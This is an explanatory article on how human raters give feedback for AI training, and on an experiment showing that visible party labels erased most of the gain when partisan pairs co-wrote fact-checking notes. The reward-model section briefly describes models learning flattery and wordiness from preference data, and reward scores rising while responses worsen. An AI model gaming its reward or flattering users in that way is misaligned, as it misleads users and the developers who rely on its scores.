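# Do teams of raters give better feedback on AI outputs, and does showing their group affiliations cancel the gain?

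## How do people give feedback on AI outputs, and where could they work together?

Human feedback on AI outputs is people's judgements of what an AI model has produced, which developers use to train the model further and to test it. The people who give this feedback, here called raters (also "annotators" or "labellers" in the literature), usually see a user's request with one or two responses to it. They record which response is better or write down what is wrong with one. Several raters may judge the same response, but each usually works alone, and the developer then aggregates (combines) their answers by majority vote, averaging or a statistical model.

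Raters could also talk to each other before they judge, or write their feedback together. It is still unclear whether that gives better feedback, and the answer may depend on what the raters know about each other. People who share an affiliation, such as a political party, may listen to each other more readily than people who do not. In the closest experiment so far, from 2026, pairs wrote fact-checking notes on political posts, with each partner's party either hidden or shown. Rating AI outputs is a different job from writing such notes.

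### From a comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a town's new parking rules, and the model produces two responses. Response A is short and correct. Response B is longer, has tidy headings and gives the wrong starting date. A rater reads both and marks A as better, and that record is called a preference label. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers favour comparisons because they want to capture preferences that nobody can write down as a rule, and because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters often mark how much better the winner is, but most developers reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

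Training requires judgements on far more responses than people could ever read. The developer therefore uses the labels to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns each response into a single score. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to labels. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is

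$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is a logistic function of the difference in scores, so adding ten points to both responses changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the labels. If the reward model starts with response B one point ahead, this loss is 1.31. If training puts A one point ahead instead, the loss falls to 0.31.

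The formula also shows why the handling of disagreement matters. Suppose four raters compare the parking summaries and three choose A. A reward model trained on all four labels has its lowest loss on this pair when it scores A about 1.1 points above B, which corresponds to a 75% probability that a rater prefers A. If the developer takes a majority vote first, only one label, for A, remains, and widening A's lead always lowers the loss on this pair. The dissenting rater then has no effect on the score, which is useful if the rater misread the responses but discards information if the rater had a reason for choosing B.

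In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of response that score highly more likely. This step can amplify small faults in the labels. If many raters had picked response B because headings look thorough, the reward model would score headings highly and the language model would learn to produce them. Lambert lists wordiness, formatting habits and flattery of the user among the biases that pass from preference data into models. If training goes too far, the reward model's scores keep rising while people find the responses worse.

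### Written critiques

A critique is a written explanation of what is wrong with a response and how to fix it, which a label in favour of A leaves out. For instance, a rater might write that the rules start in March, not in May as response B states. In *HelpSteer3*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that even a low mark for factual correctness may not help anyone find the mistake in a response thousands of words long.

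Their raters wrote 50 to 250 words on each response, starting with a verdict on a fixed scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They could search the internet but could not use language models. Three to five people critiqued each response separately. The researchers combined the three critiques whose verdicts agreed most and gave them to a different pool of people, who were to edit the response accordingly. They report that three critiques were more useful than one because people who give the same overall verdict often notice different faults. Early in the project, many editors made the changes they personally thought necessary instead of following the critiques, so the researchers had tasks reworked. The project produced examples for training one model to write critiques and another to act on them.

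A critique can also improve a reward model. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small language model to write short stories, using a reward model of similar size that learned from an expert's assessments. When the reward model learned from the expert's full written reasoning, it stayed close to the expert's judgements for much longer during training than when it learned only from the expert's scores. The expert was a stronger AI model standing in for a person, so the experiment doesn't show that hurried human raters would write equally useful reasoning.

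### How many people judge each item

The leading companies publish little about how they collect their labels. Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of the whole process, and as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data along with the methods for collecting it. Published datasets give a partial view. Training seems to commonly use one label per comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) imitates this typical practice by randomly drawing one of the four labels its dataset has for each comparison.

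Datasets that aim for higher quality collect more judgments per comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the critique data, collected labels on more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters independently judged each comparison on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers then kept the three labels closest to each other and averaged them, but dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart.

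Safety labels are collected in a similar way. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had a team of 12 raters mark conversations as safe or unsafe, with at least three labels per conversation. A majority vote decided the final label, and a quality check covered 10–15% of each batch. The labels applied to whole conversations, so when one was marked unsafe, three language models voted on whether the AI's response was harmful or only the user's request.

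These procedures handle disagreement by outvoting or discarding it. That is reasonable if outliers are usually wrong, and when Wang and colleagues reviewed their early critiques, they found that outliers did tend to be mistaken. But suppose only one of four raters had checked the date in the parking summary. The filter would remove that rater's label as an outlier, even though it was the only one based on the relevant fact. In a conversation, that rater could have mentioned the date, and the other three could have looked it up.

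### Four ways of working together

Raters do talk to each other in AI research, mostly when researchers build small sets of reference labels for testing. These conversations can take several forms, and what is recorded differs between them.

Raters can discuss a response together and then each judge it alone, which lets the developer see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind and whether any disagreement remained. *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of health misinformation, used a similar procedure. Three doctoral students scored AI responses independently, then met with a domain expert to review the cases on which they differed most. The review set the range for the final scores.

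Raters work together more closely when they try to agree on a single label. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models refuse requests, two raters coded 100 exchanges separately and then resolved their differences to produce a single reference set. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two adjudicators reviewed disputed cases together, with access to the original label, two AI models' predictions and each other's answers. If one adjudicator adopted the other's answer, that answer stood. Otherwise, a majority vote over all five labels decided. Labels produced this way don't show whether a rater who changed their answer was persuaded or gave in.

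In joint writing, two or more people agree on a single text. Raters choosing a label have only a few options, so if they disagree, someone has to change their choice to reach agreement. A written critique can include what each person noticed, such as one rater's point about the date and another's that the summary leaves out the exemption for residents. The writers still have to decide what comes first, how severe to sound and which objections to drop, and any of these decisions could go badly between people who distrust each other.

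Finally, one rater could correct another's work. This is the easiest form of collaboration to organise because the two never need to be present at the same time. Audits of finished labels are one example, and the editors in *HelpSteer3* did something similar when they revised responses based on other people's critiques. But a reviewer who misunderstands a label can overwrite it, and the original rater has no chance to reply.

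All of these can weaken the statistical protection against error that aggregation gives. Separate judgements can cancel out each other's errors because they are at least partly independent. Once raters have talked, they may share an error, and counting their votes is then less likely to cancel it out.

### What "better" feedback means

The most direct way to measure the quality of feedback is to check it against a known answer, which requires items where someone has already established the truth. Some items in RM-Bench, a test for reward models, were made by inserting an error into a good response, sometimes by changing a single word. Researchers could test raters on such items too. But much feedback concerns questions with no known answer, such as which of two stories is more engaging.

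Agreement between raters is much easier to compute, and papers report it more than anything else. The simplest version is the percentage of items on which raters give the same label. *TaP* (2025) puts the usual figure for preference labels at 60–75% and reports nearly 80% for its own. Since raters agree on some items by luck, many papers use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

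Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. In one part of *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the two raters agreed on 97.4% of items, but kappa was only 0.82, because nearly all the items fell into one category, so chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement. Open-ended conversation is harder to judge. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five raters labelled each turn. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

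High agreement can come from good judgement, but there are easier ways to get it. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) raised unanimous agreement on whether a response was correct from 61% to 75% by rewriting the instructions, for instance to tell raters to focus on major errors. Filtering out dissenters also raises agreement, and so does discussion, almost by definition. A rise in agreement after raters have talked is therefore weak evidence that their labels have improved.

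Reader ratings of helpfulness work better for critiques than for labels. Other people read each critique and rate whether it is clear, fair and useful. Accuracy alone doesn't measure whether readers can follow a critique, and a correct one that nobody can follow is of little use. But readers can also like a well-written critique that is wrong.

Finally, a developer can train a model on the feedback and test the model. This is the measure closest to the purpose of the whole exercise. It is also expensive and depends on the choice of test, as the preference data of Wang and colleagues illustrate. They trained one reward model on their English-language labels and another on their multilingual ones, for which raters had agreed somewhat less:

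| | English labels | Multilingual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (weighted kappa) | 0.89–0.90 | 0.86 |
| Reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Reward model's accuracy on JudgeBench | 73.7% | 69.4% |
| Final language model's score on Arena Hard (62.4 before training) | 87.0 | 69.8 |

The labels with the lower agreement gave the better reward model on RM-Bench, largely because that model favoured long responses less. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the order was reversed. The language model trained with the English reward model scored far higher on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. The two sets of labels also differed in size, requests and the companies that supplied the raters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of agreement. It does show that which method of collecting feedback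 looks better can depend on the measure, and the same will hold for teams.

### Human feedback beside AI feedback and automatic checks

People now supply only part of the feedback that models learn from. Developers reward correct answers directly where a computer can check them, as in mathematics and much of programming. Elsewhere they often have one AI model judge another. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to principles that people wrote, and a model also chooses between pairs of answers. A newer technique gives an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one request.

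Cost explains much of the shift. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI label costs less than a cent. He describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as consistent but with systematic faults that training then builds into the model. The AI raters in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human figure. Raters with similar habits would be expected to agree often, whether or not they are right.

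Combining human and AI feedback can work better than using either alone. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI labelling guided by humans matched a set of human-verified labels more closely than AI or human labelling alone. Lambert reports that companies still regard human data as a major technical advantage, and that later research favours sending difficult cases to people and the bulk to AI. Adding a second rater roughly doubles the price of a human label, not counting the time raters spend talking, so developers could most easily justify paying for a team on the difficult cases.

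## What happened when pairs wrote notes together, with and without seeing each other's party?

In the experiment with fact-checking notes, run in summer 2023 and published in 2026, four researchers paired up Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They modelled the task on Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets volunteers write short notes adding context to potentially misleading posts. According to X, a note appears under a post only if enough other volunteers with different points of view rate it helpful.

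DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that 88% of notes on X have the status "Needs More Ratings", which means that raters have not reached a consensus. The researchers thought X could make better use of its contributors' political variety. A note usually has one author, and people with other views only rate it afterwards. If a Democrat and a Republican drafted the note together, they might remove whatever either side would object to before anyone rated it.

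The platform has changed since the 2023 experiment. X began admitting AI writers in September 2025, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown broadly in June 2026. DiResta gives 55% for September. People still do the rating. Human contributors use aliases, so X doesn't display anyone's party, although a person's earlier notes may reveal it. X has also introduced a kind of joint writing with AI, described in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. A contributor's request for a note now also prompts an AI system to draft one, and contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. The system decides which changes to adopt, so two people never have to agree on a text, as the pairs in the experiment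 had to.

### The pairs and their task

The participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. The final data cover 432 people in 216 pairs, each made up of two Democrats, two Republicans or one of each. The researchers meant to match people at random, but Prolific had about 10,000 active Democrats and only about 3,000 active Republicans, so they sometimes paired whoever was available. They then randomly assigned each pair to the hidden or the shown condition. A difference between the two conditions is therefore stronger evidence of cause and effect than a difference between kinds of pair.

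Each pair worked on one of 40 posts from X, half favouring the Democrats and half the Republicans. Every post mentioned one of the parties by name, concerned the United States and made sense without a video or a link. Each had already received at least two real Community Notes describing it as misleading. In one post, from August 2022, Kevin McCarthy, a leading Republican in Congress, wrote that a Democratic spending bill would pay for "an army of 87,000 new IRS agents" to audit American families. In one note, a contributor objected that the tax agency was interested only in households with incomes above $400,000.

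Participants first had seven minutes alone to decide whether the post was misleading and explain why in at most 280 characters, not counting links. The instructions closely followed those of Community Notes and encouraged people to cite sources. The partners then had thirteen minutes in a chat box to repeat the task together, agreeing on a verdict and an explanation.

The two conditions differed in the chat box nicknames, which were labels such as "Democrat 1" and "Republican 2" when party was shown, and "Participant 1" and "Participant 2" when it was hidden. People in the hidden condition could still mention their party or guess their partner's, so the experiment compares having an explicit label with whatever people could learn without one. The researchers deliberately made the label blunt. On a real platform, people would more often infer a partner's politics from writing style or past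 activity.

Both partners submitted the final text. If their versions didn't match, they got a second chance, and if the versions still differed, the researchers averaged the two versions' ratings. The researchers discarded pairs in which someone had stopped replying, pasted chat messages in place of a note or misunderstood the task, as well as pairs whose notes showed they hadn't agreed. The results therefore describe only partners who managed to work together, and cannot show how often pairs fail at such a task.

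### How the researchers measured the gain

This procedure produced 648 notes, 432 by individuals and 216 by pairs. The researchers recruited another 1,610 people on Prolific, half Democrats and half Republicans, to rate the notes. Each rater saw one post with ten notes about it. They ticked whether a note gave enough context, was fair, stuck to the point, read well and had good sources, and scored its overall helpfulness from 0 to 10. On average, five Democrats and five Republicans rated each note.

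Three doctoral students from outside the United States, whom the researchers call experts, also rated every note and were told to avoid political bias. Their scores agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. All these scores measure how helpful a note seemed to its readers, and nobody checked the notes against a known answer.

The gain from joint writing is the rating of the joint note minus the average rating of the two notes that its authors first wrote alone. If $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the ratings of the solo notes and $H_{ab}$ is the rating of the joint note, then

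$$\text{gain} = H_{ab} - \frac{H_a + H_b}{2}$$

A positive gain means that a pair's joint note scored higher than the average of its members' solo notes, which is easier than scoring higher than the better one. Suppose two partners write about McCarthy's post, and the experts give their solo notes 2 and 4 points and their joint note 3.5. The solo notes average 3, so the gain is 0.5, even though the joint note scored lower than the better solo note.

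The researchers calculated the gain separately from the ratings of experts, Democrats and Republicans, so each pair has three gains.

### Joint notes against solo notes

All three groups of raters gave the joint notes higher scores on average:

| Who rated the notes | Solo notes | Joint notes | Cohen's *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.9 | 3.4 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| Democrats | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
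| Republicans | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.19 | 0.046 |

Cohen's *d* expresses the difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if joint writing had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when the *p*-value is below 0.05. The experts' scores rose by about 17%, which is a modest improvement. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen joint note would beat a randomly chosen solo note about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The experts gave the notes low scores in general, and a typical joint note got only about a third of the available points.

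The rise among partisan raters was less than half as large, and among Democrats it was not significant. But the test behind these *p*-values treats the joint and solo notes as unrelated samples, ignoring that each joint note has two earlier solo notes by the same people about the same post. Comparing each joint note with those two solo notes, as the gain does, removes much of the variation that comes from differences in post difficulty and writer skill.

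The published averages and standard errors are enough to calculate the mean gain over all 216 pairs and its uncertainty. Among experts, the gain is 0.46 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 0.25 to 0.67. It is 0.25 among Republican raters (0.07 to 0.43) and 0.20 among Democratic raters (0.02 to 0.38). So the Democrats probably did find the joint notes slightly more helpful, although the lower end of their interval is close to zero. These intervals treat the pairs as independent, but several pairs worked on each post, so the real uncertainty could be somewhat larger.

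Length doesn't explain the overall rise, since the joint notes were about half a word shorter than the solo notes, averaged over both conditions. The researchers also ran a regression, which estimates how the gain varies with several features of the notes at once. For a pair whose joint note matched its solo notes in length, number of links, use of figures and reading level, the regression predicts a gain of 0.40 points among experts, close to the overall average. But everyone wrote alone before they wrote together, so some of the gain may have come from a second attempt at the same task rather than from the partner.

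### Hidden against shown

The averages over all pairs conceal a large difference between the two conditions. Nearly all of the gain came from pairs who could not see each other's party:

| Who rated the notes | Gain, party hidden | Gain, party shown | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.004 |
| Democrats | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.49 | 0.006 |
| Republicans | 0.54 | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.001 |

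(The differences come from figures with more decimals.)

The loss was similar across the three sets of raters, at 0.5 to 0.6 points. All three results would remain significant after a standard correction for running three tests. A second method, which repeatedly resampled the data and so did not assume the scores followed a bell curve, gave even lower *p*-values.

So did showing party undo the benefit of working together? By the experts' ratings, it removed about four fifths of it, since 0.16 of 0.76 points remained. Whether that remainder is real is uncertain. There were 108 pairs in the shown condition, and their gains had a standard deviation of 1.5, so the 95% confidence interval is

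$$0.16 \pm 1.98 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{108}} = 0.16 \pm 0.29$$

or from −0.13 to 0.45. Pairs who saw each other's party may have gained nothing at all, or they may have kept more than half of what the other pairs gained. The "four fifths" is just as uncertain, because it is a ratio of two estimates that each have an error. An interval for the share lost runs from about a third to slightly more than the whole.

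The gain disappeared in the partisan raters' scores when pairs could see each other's party. The average differences were slightly negative, and the researchers suggest that political cues may in some cases make a pair's work worse than its members' work alone. The averages don't establish this, because their confidence intervals run from about −0.3 to 0.2 for both parties' raters, which fits a small harm, no effect or a small benefit. The evidence that showing party reduced the gain is much stronger. By the experts' scores, the reduction was 0.60, with a wide confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.00 that is entirely above zero.

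Gains varied far more among pairs in the same condition than the average gain differed between conditions. If the gains follow a bell curve, experts judged that about 69% of pairs improved on their solo notes when party was hidden, compared with about 54% when it was shown. The condition accounts for less than 5% of the variation in gains. The effect matters in a system with thousands of pairs, but it is of very little use for predicting how any one pair will do.

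The pattern also matters for a platform like X, where a note needs approval from people who usually disagree. Writing together raised a note's standing with both Democrats and Republicans when party was hidden, but with neither group when party was shown.

### Showing party also hurt pairs from the same party

Distrust is the obvious explanation, since a Democrat who learns that their partner is a Republican may discount everything the partner suggests. If distrust were the only cause, the labels would hurt mixed pairs but have no effect on same-party pairs, or even help them.

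This can be checked with the researchers' regression, which compares the other three groups with same-party pairs in the shown condition. In the experts' ratings, that baseline group gained 0.113 on average. The gain was 0.534 points higher for same-party pairs in the hidden condition, 0.141 higher for mixed pairs in the shown condition and 0.847 higher for mixed pairs in the hidden condition. Adding each difference to the baseline gives that group's average gain, and the same applies to the partisan raters. The size of each group can be calculated from the standard errors.

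| | Pairs | Gain, experts | Gain, Democrats | Gain, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, party hidden | 38 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Mixed, party shown | 36 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Same party, hidden | 70 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Same party, shown | 72 | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.13 |

The experiment gives no good reason to think that showing party labels did more damage in mixed pairs than in same-party pairs. When partners could see each other's party, same-party pairs scored 0.53 points lower in the experts' ratings (*p* = 0.038), 0.66 lower in the Republican raters' (*p* = 0.003) and 0.38 lower in the Democratic raters', which is not quite significant (*p* = 0.077). Mixed pairs scored 0.71, 0.41 and 0.68 points lower, respectively. The experts' ratings suggest a slightly larger loss in mixed pairs, but the difference is only 0.17 points, with a confidence interval from −0.69 to 1.03.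 In the Republican raters' scores, the loss was larger for same-party pairs.

Distrust doesn't easily explain that result. The researchers propose that people who see a partner's party may judge suggestions by who made them rather than by the evidence. This could still apply to same-party pairs if they accepted each other's ideas too easily. Partners who know they share a party may also feel less need to cite a source or tone down a partisan phrase. Or the labels may have made a fact-checking task political for everyone. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these possibilities.

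The researchers also divided the pairs into six types, according to whether two Democrats, two Republicans or a mixed pair wrote about a Democratic or a Republican post. With three groups of raters, that makes 18 comparisons between pairs who saw each other's party and pairs who didn't. In all 18, the average gain was higher when party was hidden. Only three of the differences were significant, which is unsurprising with about 18 pairs on each side of a comparison. All three came from same-party pairs writing about a post from their own side.

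By the experts' ratings, Democratic pairs also seemed more sensitive to the labels than Republican pairs. When labels were shown, Democratic pairs' gain fell from 0.88 to −0.17 on Democratic posts and from 0.75 to −0.13 on Republican posts. Republican pairs' gain fell only from 0.98 to 0.78 on Democratic posts. On Republican posts they gained almost nothing with or without labels, so there was little gain to lose. But by the partisan raters' scores, Republican pairs' gain on Republican posts also fell below zero, from 0.33 to −0.53 among Democratic raters and from 0.35 to −0.38 among Republican raters. The groups are too small to conclude that one party's members cope better with the labels.

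### Did mixed pairs do better?

The researchers also expected mixed pairs to improve more than same-party pairs, because the partners would bring different views. They found this only for Republican posts, where mixed pairs gained 0.78 in the experts' ratings and pairs of two Republicans gained 0.11 (*p* = 0.046). On Democratic posts, mixed pairs gained 0.50 and pairs of two Democrats gained 0.36, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.73).

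The result for Republican posts is weak evidence. The researchers made four such comparisons with the experts' ratings, and the other three were not significant. Even if the make-up of a pair had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125, well below this result's *p*-value of 0.046.

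Democratic and Republican raters also disagreed about the advantage of mixed pairs. Democratic raters saw a clear advantage for mixed pairs over Republican pairs on Republican posts (*p* = 0.003), and an advantage over pairs of two Democrats (*p* = 0.021). Republican raters saw no reliable difference in either case. If the Democrat in a mixed pair made the note more critical of the Republican post, that could explain some of the disagreement, because Democratic readers would have more reason to welcome the change than Republican readers.

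Party labels seem to matter here as well. Mixed pairs beat same-party pairs by 0.31 points in the experts' ratings when partners could not see each other's party, and by 0.14 when they could. Neither difference is significant. Still, mixed pairs with party hidden had the highest average gain in all three sets of ratings, and same-party pairs with party hidden did better than mixed pairs with party shown. On these figures, a designer of such a system would have more reason to hide party than to insist on mixed pairs. The researchers recommend matching people with different views without telling them so.

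### What changed in the notes and the chats

If the labels made the notes less helpful, they should have changed the text or the conversation that led to it, so the researchers looked at both.

Joint notes were on average two words longer than their authors' solo notes in the hidden condition and three words shorter in the shown condition. This five-word difference is significant (*p* = 0.017) and not trivial in a text of at most 280 characters. Pairs in the shown condition also added fewer links, but the difference was tiny and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.51).

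Raters liked both words and links. In a regression that includes both, each additional word went with 0.03 more points of gain from the experts, and each additional link with 1.1 more points. The same regression estimates how much the labels would matter if pairs in both conditions had changed their notes' length and number of links equally:

| Who rated the notes | Loss when party is shown | Loss with length and links held equal |
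|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Democrats | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Republicans | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Length and links thus account for about a third of the loss, mostly because of length. For the experts, five words at 0.03 points each come to about 0.16 of the 0.20 points that length and links explain together. The remaining two thirds of the loss is still significant for every group of raters.

Even the third is only an association, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the length of the notes. Partners who had less to say may have written shorter notes, and raters may have disliked the missing content rather than the length. So padding a note with five words would not necessarily recover 0.16 points.

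The researchers used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to score from 0 to 4 how much the partners in each chat talked about parties and ideology, how much they brought up their own or each other's affiliation, how much they disagreed, and how much they gave way. The model scored each chat seven times, and the researchers kept the most frequent score. The seven runs agreed closely, with values of Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) between 0.82 and 0.91, but this shows only that the model was consistent with itself.

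None of the four scores differed significantly between the conditions. When partners could see each other's party, they mentioned affiliation, disagreed and gave way slightly more on average, but differences of that size could be due to chance.

The researchers intended this partly as a check that the labels made people more conscious of party, but it is inconclusive on that point. The model scored only what partners typed, with instructions to give a zero for affiliation unless someone stated or strongly implied it. A person who sees "Republican 2" beside every message has no need to mention party. The scores would also miss a suggestion that someone kept to themselves, or a source that nobody looked up because the partner seemed likely to agree anyway, so the labels could have done harm without leaving any trace in the chat. The researchers interpret the result as a change in the social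 setting of the work and cite earlier experiments in which party cues caused friction, but their own transcripts contain no clear sign of it.

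## How much of that gain came from working together?

Working together may explain only part of the 0.46 points that joint notes gained in the experts' ratings, because the joint note was also everyone's second attempt. Before two partners met in the chat box, each had spent up to seven minutes alone writing about the same post. Anyone who judged the post misleading had also answered questions about it, such as what kind of error it contained and whether it could do much harm. The partners then had up to thirteen more minutes to think, and writers often improve a text on a second attempt without any help.

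Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the problem in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation is Limited*. They chose the fixed order because research on teams suggests that people collaborate better after writing down their own ideas. For future experiments, they propose varying the order or having some people write only as a pair. But people who write alone after a discussion will use what their partner told them. A more direct control would be a group of people who write alone for seven minutes and then revise alone for thirteen. Their improvement would show how much a second attempt helps, and any further gain by pairs would come from having a partner.

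### Why the effect of the labels survives

The fixed order does much less damage to the comparison between pairs who saw party labels and pairs who didn't, because both had the same second attempt. Let $R$ be the number of points people would gain by revising alone, and let $P$ be what a partner adds or takes away. Then

$$\text{gain}_{\text{hidden}} = R + P_{\text{hidden}}, \qquad \text{gain}_{\text{shown}} = R + P_{\text{shown}}$$

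and subtracting one from the other removes $R$:

$$P_{\text{hidden}} - P_{\text{shown}} = 0.76 - 0.16 = 0.60$$

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so $R$ should be about the same in both conditions. The labels could have made people less willing to improve even their own sentences, but the formula would include that effect of the labels in $P_{\text{shown}}$.

One remaining weakness is that the researchers discarded failed pairs after assigning the conditions. If the labels made certain pairs more likely to fail, the pairs left in the two conditions would no longer be comparable. The equal final counts of 108 pairs per condition do little to rule this out, because the researchers were recruiting towards a target number for each type of pair.

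The pairs who saw labels also give a rough idea of how large $R$ could be. They had a second attempt too, and gained only 0.16 points from the experts and nothing from the partisan raters. So either a second attempt was worth little, or a partner with a party label was worse than no partner at all. Nobody measured $R$, but it is easy to see what different values would imply for the experts' ratings:

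| Assumed value of revising alone | Partner's contribution, party hidden | Partner's contribution, party shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 0.16 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.24 |

In the first row, showing party affiliation removes about four fifths of the partner's contribution. In the second it removes all of the contribution, and in the third it makes a helpful partner harmful. The experiment can't show which row is right, so the size of the benefit from a partner is much less certain than the size of the harm from showing affiliation.

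### Revising alone after feedback from an AI model

The nearest evidence on revision without a human partner comes from *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025), by two of the same researchers. In that study, 893 Democrats and Republicans on Prolific were asked to write notes on 40 political posts from X. Participants had ten minutes to write a note of at most 280 characters, then received a comment of up to the same length and had seven minutes to revise alone.

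GPT-4, a far weaker language model than current ones, wrote all the comments. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three kinds of comment. An argumentative comment opposed the note, a supportive one added arguments for it, and a neutral one only rephrased it. The researchers told about half of the participants that a human expert had written the comment, and to make this plausible, they had everyone wait two and a half minutes for it. Another 1,354 people, half from each party, rated how helpful the notes were before and after the revision.

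The researchers measured how much people used the feedback by how similar in meaning the revised note was to the comment. An increase of 0.1 in similarity, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was associated with 43% higher odds of improvement among Democratic raters and 28% higher odds among Republican raters. One participant kept their original position but borrowed phrasing from an argumentative comment, and their note's ratings rose. Another ignored the comment, and their note's ratings fell.

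Mohammadi and Yasseri's own figures give good reason to doubt their conclusion that argumentative feedback produced the most substantial gains, provided that people engaged with it. Compared with neutral comments, argumentative comments roughly halved the odds of a better outcome among Democratic raters (*p* < 0.001) and cut them by 28% among Republican raters (*p* = 0.029). If half of the notes had improved after a neutral comment, the Democrats' figure would mean that only about 34% improved after an argumentative one. Supportive comments did not differ significantly from neutral ones in either group's ratings.

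The claim about engagement depends on how quickly the chance of improvement rises as people use more of the comment. This slope was steepest for argumentative comments, but the difference from neutral comments could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.53 and 0.17). The chance of improvement also started lower for argumentative comments. In the researchers' model of the Democrats' ratings, an argumentative comment does worse than a neutral one even at a similarity of 1. In the model of the Republicans' ratings, it does better only above about 0.85, but participants in the argumentative group averaged about 0.77. People also chose how much feedback to use, so the more careful writers may have both used more of it and written better notes.

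The researchers' classification of notes as improved, unchanged or declined adds further noise. They rescaled the ratings so that an average note scored about zero, then divided each change by the size of the first score. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 therefore counts as an improvement because the score doubled, but a rise from 1.0 to 1.7 counts as no change because 70% is below their threshold of about 79%.

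This experiment doesn't supply the missing value of $R$, because everyone received feedback before revising. The neutral group comes closest, since its comments contained no new arguments, but participants could still copy GPT-4's tidier wording. The result does bear on what a partner contributes, because people who read an opposing view used less of the comment and wrote worse revisions than people who read a paraphrase of their own note. Unlike the pairs in the chat box, who had to agree on a text, a lone writer can ignore a comment.

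How much of a comment people used did not depend significantly on its supposed source or on whether the post came from their own party's side. Democrats used slightly more of the feedback than Republicans did.

### Did raters reward substance or length?

A better score could also reflect features that raters like for superficial reasons. Juncosa and colleagues estimated how the gain from joint writing varied with four changes in the text. Each figure below is the number of points that went with one change when the other three stayed the same:

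| Change from the solo notes to the joint note | Experts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more link | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Ten more words | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Numbers added where neither solo note had any | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Reading level one school grade higher | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Gain with none of these changes | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Only links and words had significant effects, and they did so in all three groups. One extra link raised the experts' ratings about as much as 35 extra words, which is a large part of a note limited to 280 characters. The standard deviation of the change in length across pairs was about 15 words, which corresponds to nearly half a point, or about as much as the average gain.

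Length and links help explain which pairs gained most, but not why pairs gained on average, because the average joint note was no longer than the solo notes and had only slightly more links. The gain that remains when none of the four features changes is statistically significant among experts and Republican raters, but among Democrats it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.079). Together, the four features account for only about a quarter of the variation in gains.

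Raters who rewarded links were partly doing what the researchers had asked. The criteria they ticked included good sources and enough context, and adding context usually makes a note longer. The instructions didn't favour length for its own sake. But raters had about ten minutes for ten notes, which left little time to open a link and read the page. A link to decisive evidence and a link to an irrelevant article count equally in the regression, and they may also look equally good to a hurried rater.

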